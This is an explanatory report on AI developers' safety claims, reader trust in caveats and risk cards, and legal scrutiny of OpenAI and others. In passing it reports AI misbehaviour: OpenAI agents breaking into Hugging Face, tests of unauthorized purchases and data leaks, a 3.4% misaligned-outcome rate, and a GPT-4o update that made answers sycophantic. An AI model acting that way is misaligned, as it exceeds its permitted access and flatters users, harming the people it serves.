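Peters and colleagues also asked people and AI models which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare general claim, "XYZ is an effective treatment", 52% of the time, on the grounds that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. Only about 6% of the people who expressed a preference chose that claim, and most preferred "This study suggests". DeepSeek chose the bare claim just 4% of the time, so not all models favor it.

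The researchers cite earlier work which found that language models often replace qualified claims with general ones when they summarise scientific texts. A model summarising a system card could easily turn OpenAI's 3.4% figure for GPT-6 Astra into "Astra rarely takes harmful actions". The user would then have a general claim with no mention of a test, and laypeople find such claims more credible than specialists do. Even a user who would have been suspicious of the original figure couldn't ask about conditions that the summary had left out.

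The experiment is only indirect evidence for that outcome. A model that gives a sentence a high credibility rating won't necessarily summarise a document badly. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also have successors, which may behave differently. And some of the high ratings may have been reasonable, because DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related research. This defence is weaker for a new AI model, since there is hardly any independent research on it in launch week.

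A chatbot could also make a lay reader more like an expert, but only if the reader knows which questions are worth asking. If someone asks how many trials the 3.4% is based on, a good model should be able to search the card and report that OpenAI doesn't give the number.

### Warnings and risk cards

Many chatbots carry a very generic warning, such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this warning with much more detailed ones in a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults. This may be the closest anyone has come to testing general against specific statements about AI, though it tested warnings rather than assurances.

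One group of 116 people saw only the standard line. The other 384 read a series of cards, each of which named a risk, showed a health conversation in which a chatbot answered poorly, and explained what was wrong with the answer. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and rated how much they trusted AI for health information.

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 after the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, a random person from the card group would trust AI less than a random person from the standard-line group about 62% of the time.

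Some of that difference may come from effort, because the people who read the cards also had to rate the importance of each risk and write a short reflection. Comparing two kinds of card tests specificity more fairly. One kind described the risks of language models in general and the other described risks particular to health, but both used health conversations as examples. The health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than the general ones. Explaining why language models make such errors had no clear additional effect.

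The researchers had hoped that the cards would also make people more confident about when to rely on AI. On average they didn't, but the effect differed between readers. Participants had answered two questions testing their knowledge of AI. Among those who saw only the standard line, the people who knew least trusted AI most and were the surest that they knew when to rely on it. The table gives rough estimates of what the cards changed, which combine the average effects with the published interaction coefficients.

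| Correct answers out of two | Change in trust | Change in confidence about when to rely on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The cards seem to have made the least informed people less trusting and less confident, and the best informed people more confident. These results come from exploratory tests of ten possible interactions. The interaction for confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for ten tests, but the one for trust (p = 0.033) would not.

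The experiment also doesn't show that anyone made better decisions. Lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted AI too much before, and Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, not how well people chose when to rely on a chatbot. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Some drew the wrong lesson, including one who took an example about privacy to mean that the AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. Others dismissed the examples because the chatbots they used gave better answers.

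The cards contained worked examples instead of failure rates. People who knew little about AI could see what had gone wrong in a conversation, but they would not have known whether a 3.4% failure rate was high, so a table of percentages might have affected them much less.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the placement of standard disclaimers in a small exploratory study. Its 52 participants, most of whom had a master's degree, read short paragraphs of general information about finance, medicine and AI. Each paragraph had a disclaimer at the top, one at the end in ordinary or bold type, or none. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The average was 3.40 out of 5 for bold type and 3.12 for no disclaimer, and placement made no significant difference. People reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't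 be measuring influence very well.

The participants' comments are more useful than the ratings. Some trusted the system more because they took the disclaimer about AI as a sign that it was honest about its limits. The study is too small to show how common this reaction is. If it is common, admissions like OpenAI's that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor might reassure some readers when they ought to worry them. It would also mean that highly educated people can treat a caveat as a reason for trust without thinking much about what it says.

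### Who reads the documents

This would matter little for system cards if only specialists read them, but there don't seem to be any published figures on who opens the cards from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of the evidence concerns the shorter model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) reports that the users of model cards are often developers, who want to know whether a model will let their own system comply with laws and ethical guidelines. The cards may not help them much, since the paper found that they concentrate on capability and reliability and tend to neglect topics such as fairness and user autonomy.

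In a survey described in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the section on bias, risks and limitations ranked second among the model card sections that readers look at first. People may overstate their interest in risks when asked. Zhou and colleagues also cite a finding that only 17.4% of model cards on the platform had that section filled in, so readers often have nothing to read.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) offers indirect evidence of what practitioners use. In a sample of 18 model cards for popular models, 12 discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. The features most closely linked to popularity were those that help someone understand a model, try it, trace it to related work or code, and cite it. That suggests many practitioners treat the card mainly as a manual. But the sample is small, and developers may document a model more carefully once it is popular.

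People who work with test results seem to ask about the details behind them. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 such people, including engineers at start-ups, government evaluators and policy staff. Ten raised or discussed the problem that a single score hides differences within a test. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own networks for a project on better reporting, so the interviewees were probably more interested in such details than most technical readers are.

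An expert who wants the details behind a score will often be unable to get them and have to take the developer's word for it, just as a customer does. Reuel and colleagues also collected about 102,000 published results, though the collection is a community project and will have missed some of what developers publish. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The collection included 180 pairs of results in which the developer and an outsider had each reported the same model's performance on the same test. The outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of those settings, and the developers' contained none.

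Experts don't necessarily want longer documents either. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reports a study in which 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people carried out a task using either a full report or a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system. All three groups preferred the card, including 58% of developers and 58% of compliance experts, and ordinary people preferred it more strongly. Even with the card, ordinary people wrote emails that were rated lower on average (2.92) than those by compliance experts (3.59) and developers (3.53).

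Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova note that model cards and similar documents are becoming central to compliance with laws such as the EU AI Act. Lawyers and civil-society groups now have to use them too, and many of these readers are experts in fields other than machine learning.

### Where the simple hypothesis fails

Specialists can be more sensitive to wording than laypeople are. Peters and colleagues had predicted that scientists' ratings would change less from one version of a finding to another. But when a finding moved from the present to the past tense, psychologists lowered their rating of how widely it applied by about half a point more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by about a quarter of a point more. The scientists seem to have taken the tense as a sign of how much the authors were claiming. Laypeople thought the past-tense findings applied almost as widely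 as the present-tense ones. A developer that writes "in our tests, the model did not leak data" may therefore get its meaning across to specialists but leave customers thinking that the model doesn't leak data.

Experts can also be satisfied too easily. The car salespeople in Loschelder and colleagues' experiment accepted an over-precise price once the seller mentioned an appraisal and three adjustments. The seller didn't say how large the adjustments were or offer to show the appraisal. The researchers leave open whether a reason with no content would have worked too. A sentence about method in a system card, such as one giving the number of internal tasks in a simulation, could likewise satisfy a technical reader who can't inspect the tasks.

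Laypeople respond to content when they can judge it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the people who knew least about AI appear to have changed their minds the most after reading conversations in which someone had pointed out the chatbot's mistake. One participant had thought some of the chatbot's answers were fine until then.

The hypothesis also treats expertise as something a reader either has or lacks. A system card covers hacking, biological weapons, medical advice and much else, and nobody is a specialist in all of it. Some skills probably carry over, as the estate agents' experience did when they bargained over a yacht. A virologist who runs clinical trials will notice when a failure rate lacks a sample size, whichever chapter it appears in. But she may be little better than any other customer at judging whether the jailbreak prompts in the cybersecurity chapter were hard or easy.

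## How regulators treat AI developers' safety statements

A regulator can disprove an exact claim more easily than a vague one, so a developer that wanted only to avoid lawsuits might keep its safety claims vague. Some laws reduce the advantage of vagueness. California forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but protects honest mistakes, and the European Union expects large developers to justify their safety judgements to regulators in detail. The EU also now bans vague environmental claims that a company can't back up.

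No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI developer's safety claim was deceptive. The evidence is therefore mostly the laws, regulators' accusations and a few settlements with small companies.

### Deception and evidence

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead. It presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material. Investors who sue over vague assurances get no such presumption, and judges often dismiss those assurances as puffery.

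The FTC also considers the audience, so it judges a safety message aimed at parents by how a reasonable parent would understand it. But the 1983 test allows puffery, because the FTC said it would generally not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously.

A company must also have evidence for an objective claim before making it. If it advertises that tests prove something, it must have those tests. If it cites no evidence, the FTC decides how much it needed based on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts would expect.

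OpenAI would therefore need records of a test that produced GPT-6 Astra's 3.4% misaligned-outcome rate in order to publish it. It would need evidence about ordinary use only if reasonable readers would take the figure to describe that. For "our most aligned model", the first question would be whether the phrase is an objective claim. If it isn't, OpenAI needs no evidence for it, which gives vague wording a legal advantage.

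Regulators have already acted against smaller companies over exact figures. In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than guessing, because Workado had trained it only on academic writing. The settlement required Workado to have reliable evidence for any future claim about the detector's effectiveness.

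The closest precedent for a published failure rate is Texas's September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that when it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims.

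In both cases the number made the regulator's job easier, because the regulator could compare it with the evidence. Both companies settled before trial and were far smaller than OpenAI, so the cases are a poor guide to how a large developer would fare in court. But the regulators objected to exact figures that lacked support, and both settlements left the company free to publish those it could support.

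On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency had opened an industry-wide inquiry that included two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. An inquiry isn't an accusation, and many end without a lawsuit.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in a case that also names its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) explains that state law has a test for deception much like the FTC's. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

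Florida's lawsuit opens with a screenshot from OpenAI's page for parents that contains the line "Built with safety in mind", according to Waagmeester (2026), in *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. Florida replies "Not so." in the first sentence of its case. The table sorts OpenAI's line and other statements that Florida quotes or describes.

| Statement by OpenAI or Altman | Type | What could show it to be false |
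|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Generic | Little short of proof that OpenAI ignored safety |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Generic | Evidence about the company's real priorities |
| ChatGPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Generic | Perhaps nothing, though comparisons with real experts could embarrass OpenAI |
| On data science tasks, ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" | Partly specific: a kind of task and a comparison, but no score | A repeat of the test |
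| Deep research "produces cited, structured outputs" | Checkable, though it contains no measurement | Answers without citations, which any user could notice |
| 20% of OpenAI's computing power will go to research on keeping advanced AI under control | Specific | The company's records |

The statements about ChatGPT's safety are all generic, and most of the statements that a user or researcher could test are about what it can do. Florida's quotation also makes the data science claim look vaguer than it was, because it leaves out the name of the test, DSBench, which OpenAI gave in its original announcement.

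The 20% pledge is the only safety statement in the table with a number. Florida alleges, citing The New Yorker, that the research team received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power. But in July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. If its capacity later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total, so the size of the shortfall depends on whether Florida's figure is a share of the 2023 capacity or of a later total. It is harder to dispute Florida's other complaints, that much of the team's share was on the oldest machines and that OpenAI then dissolved the team.

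Yet Florida does not include the pledge in its formal list of deceptive statements. In that list, it accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT is safe, can carry out complex tasks, has human characteristics and is adequately tested for safety. The state may have left out the pledge because it did not consider it material to consumers. A parent choosing a homework helper would probably care whether it is safe for children, but not how OpenAI divides its computers between teams.

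"Adequate" testing is itself vague, so Florida gives specifics. It alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o, an earlier model, instead of the months needed, in order to launch a day before Google. It adds that OpenAI's preparedness team later described the process as "squeezed". A court could decide whether one week was enough without first deciding what "safe" means.

Florida also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about ChatGPT's dangers. This claim could avoid a puffery defence, even if OpenAI's slogans were vague, because it concerns what the company left out.

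Some of Florida's evidence comes from OpenAI's more candid publications. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input. Florida cites the sentence as proof that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. It also quotes OpenAI's 2025 admission that a GPT-4o update had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Specific admissions like these would help a careful reader, but they also help a state prove that the company knew about a problem.

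Florida's complaint is that the advertisements people see don't mention ChatGPT's mistakes. OpenAI could reply that it can't have hidden a danger it described in public. But that description is in a long technical report for specialists, which parents generally don't read, so it may do little to correct the advertisements.

### Nine more states

Eight other states sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. Texas sued later that month.

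These states also object mainly to general assurances. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, summarized the disputed message as "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe". Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports the accusation that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* describes allegations of a narrower claim, that the chatbot is safe for children under 13. If the states can show that OpenAI made this claim, it would be easier to test than "safe" alone because it names an age group.

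The ten lawsuits are not independent assessments. The Texas attorney general's press release, which appears in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), repeats Florida's list of harms almost word for word, and the October suits' accusation about safety testing closely matches an item on that list. The states seem to share a legal theory, so one persuasive ruling on it could affect most of the cases.

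States suing OpenAI want courts to control what the company says as well as what it does. Eight states are seeking civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Florida similarly wants to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida then asked, on September 28, for a temporary injunction, which would apply before any trial. The order would bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Florida argues that OpenAI has in effect endorsed the request by publicly asking governments for limits. So the state is using OpenAI's general remarks about policy, as well as its product claims, against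 it.

OpenAI has answered mostly by describing its safeguards. In June it told NPR that it had "industry leading protections" for minors, including parental controls and a tool that predicts users' ages. The phrase is as generic as the claims Florida disputes, but people can check whether the tools exist and how well they work. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that, after the Texas suit, OpenAI said it had worked with experts to reduce risks and wanted industry-wide rules.

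The rulings so far don't help settle whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports a federal judge's decision about which court should hear the Florida case. In November, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) still listed the injunction request as under deliberation.

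There is no sign yet that OpenAI has pleaded puffery against the states. It has asked a federal court to dismiss private lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, but on other grounds. It argues that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT isn't legally a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). OpenAI renewed its request in November after the plaintiffs amended their claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Those cases are mainly about responsibility for violence, so a puffery defense would be less useful there.

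Puffery would be a natural but awkward defence to the states' claims about slogans. OpenAI would have to argue that no reasonable parent relies on a statement that a product was "built with safety in mind", even though its marketing staff presumably hope that parents do.

### California's and New York's rules

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

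Neither rule applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception should cover a developer that carefully runs a test, publishes the result and later finds a fault in the test. It might not cover a developer that honestly believed its figure but never checked it, because relying on an unchecked figure may not be reasonable.

The law covers much less than a typical system card. It defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a biological attack. That definition probably excludes OpenAI's test of unauthorized purchases and data leaks in workplace tools, as well as most claims about mental health.

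SB 53 makes no exception for puffery, so a vague statement such as "we manage catastrophic risks responsibly" could in principle break the law by misleading people. California would first have to show what the statement meant, and then that it was misleading. Even then, a judge might decide that nobody would rely on it.

The law also makes some promises binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish it with a justification within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

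The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety documents. That wording would have protected developers who made honest mistakes even more strongly than California's exception does, because a developer could have been careless without breaking the rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

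### The Midas Project's allegation

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that SB 53 requires. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that under the framework, OpenAI assesses each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and assigns it to one of three tiers for each risk.

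OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra. It didn't publish a tier for any of them in any of the four kinds of risk, so twelve ratings are missing. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

Anyone could check this by looking for the tiers in the framework and the three system cards, without access to a model, a test or OpenAI's internal records. If OpenAI had promised only to "carefully consider" the four risks, critics would have found very little to complain about in the same cards.

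OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fitted legal requirements. The company did publish detailed assessments of Astra under the older policy.

This reply is reasonable for cyberattacks and weapons, which both policies cover. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy doesn't assess. That category also matters most after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, but that may not be enough, because SB 53 requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework.

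The Midas Project can't enforce the law itself and can only hope that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes up the case. He told TheWrap in September that his office was looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic. The maximum penalty for three violations is $3 million, which ChatGPT earns in a little over an hour at the $2 billion a month in revenue that Waagmeester reports. The damage to OpenAI's reputation, and any order to publish the ratings, would probably matter more.

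Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, says of AI developers under the law, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." This is both the law's main limitation and its strength. California can hold OpenAI to three tiers because OpenAI itself specified three.

### What the EU requires

The European Union gives developers less freedom to decide what to disclose. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code lists four risks that every signatory must consider, the same four as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

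A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. The report has to contain:

- a description of the model and how the developer intends it to behave
- the reasons why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with its safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- an account of how it identified and analysed the risks, including uncertainties, assumptions and test results
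- random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from relevant tests
- a description of its safeguards and their limits
- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why it used none

A developer couldn't meet these requirements with "our most aligned model", or with "3.4%" alone. Officials could use the samples to judge whether the test questions were hard and whether the grader had scored the answers sensibly, which the public can't do for OpenAI's workplace test. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

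The public may see little of this, however. Signatories send the report to the AI Office and have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. Customers could still see only a generic safety claim, without the evidence regulators receive. They might benefit indirectly, because a developer is less likely to exaggerate in public if regulators have the underlying results.

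### Europe's ban on vague green claims

The EU is much stricter about vague praise in environmental advertising. Directive 2024/825, which member states had to apply from September 27, 2026, prohibits a "generic environmental claim" unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance relevant to the claim. The directive's examples include "eco-friendly", "green" and "climate friendly".

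A company can avoid the ban by being specific. For example, it can replace "climate friendly packaging" with a statement that all of the energy used to make the packaging comes from renewable sources. It may also keep a general phrase if it explains the phrase clearly and prominently in the same place. Either way, the claim must be true, because the older rules against misleading claims still apply.

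Promises have to meet a stricter standard. A company that says it will become greener needs clear, public and verifiable commitments, a realistic plan for carrying them out, and regular checks by an independent expert. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research would have been much easier to assess under such a rule, because officials could have asked for the plan and the expert's findings while the research team still existed.

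Even EU consumer law generally tolerates exaggerated statements that a company doesn't mean people to take literally. The directive makes an exception for environmental claims, partly because shoppers can't easily check them. The same reasoning applies to AI safety claims, since customers rarely see the failures they are worried about.

If a similar rule covered AI, OpenAI could perhaps keep the phrase "our most aligned model", because its launch page also has a table comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The dispute would be about whether the table was prominent enough, since it is further down the page. A developer couldn't instead demonstrate "recognised excellent performance", because AI safety has no equivalent of the EU's official ecolabel.

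A ban on vague claims might also lead companies to say less. In a 2022 survey by South Pole, a climate consultancy, nearly a quarter of companies with science-based emissions targets said they didn't plan to publicise them. The survey predates the directive, and companies may stay quiet for many reasons, but it shows that firms with something to report don't always report it. For AI, a ban on generic claims would work better alongside a duty to publish results, so that developers couldn't comply just by removing vague wording.

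### Whether liability makes developers vaguer

Florida used OpenAI's admission about criminal advice to argue that the company knew of the danger, and the Midas Project used OpenAI's risk tiers to accuse it of breaking the law. OpenAI could have avoided both problems by writing less. Unfortunately, a cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to leave such admissions out of its next report and risk tiers out of its next framework.

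The threat of lawsuits may also have made online privacy policies vaguer. The FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deception since its 1998 case against GeoCities, an early web-hosting company. Privacy policies have since become notorious for loose phrases such as "we may share your information with our partners". Lawsuits are not the only reason for this vagueness, since companies also want freedom to use customers' data.

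The risk that penalties will discourage exact statements is probably smaller for test results than for promises. Suppose a careful developer publishes 100 exact figures about catastrophic risk, and two turn out to be wrong through honest mistakes. If the law fined it $1 million for each error, it would pay $2 million, whereas it would have paid nothing had it published only vague descriptions. Under California's good-faith exception, it pays nothing in either case. The exception removes most of the legal risk of publishing exact figures about catastrophic risk in good faith, but it does not apply under consumer law, where the FTC can call a false claim deceptive even if the company believed it.

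US securities law rewards specific caveats. It protects listed companies' forecasts from some investor lawsuits if they come with "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts generally expect these to address the company's actual business rather than repeat boilerplate. The protection could soon matter to OpenAI, which is preparing to go public, although it doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering.

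SB 53 gives sincere promises no such protection, so a developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty even if it intended to follow it. The developer can avoid this by changing the framework first, but making vague promises from the start is easier. If liability does encourage vagueness, the effect should therefore be clearest in safety frameworks.

But the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague before SB 53 took effect, and xAI had dropped its thresholds before California's governor signed it. Companies may have expected such a law, but they evidently avoid committing themselves even without one in force.

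Vague wording also offers less protection than it once did. Florida began its case with a slogan, and ten states are now challenging the general message that ChatGPT is safe. If OpenAI defeats them by arguing that the message is mere puffery, other developers will have good reason to prefer slogans to figures. If the states win, a generic claim could become riskier than a well-supported number, which OpenAI could defend with records.

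Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The timing fits the theory that liability discourages promises, since SB 53 had made some safety frameworks binding less than eight weeks earlier.

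Anthropic gave other reasons. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A company might not admit to a legal motive, but Anthropic had already published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 in December 2025, which is a better reason to doubt that the law was the main cause. Breaking the voluntary pause commitment probably wouldn't have violated SB 53, though a regulator could still have called it deceptive under consumer law.

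The new policy also made Anthropic more specific in some ways, adding public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, such as the February one that METR criticised. Although Anthropic had weakened a promise about what it would do, it gave outsiders more material for judging the risks of its current models.

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have one framework for California's law and another that they describe as their main or voluntary policy. This makes specific promises harder to interpret, because a customer who reads that a developer "will" do something has to know which document the sentence comes from to tell whether California can enforce it.
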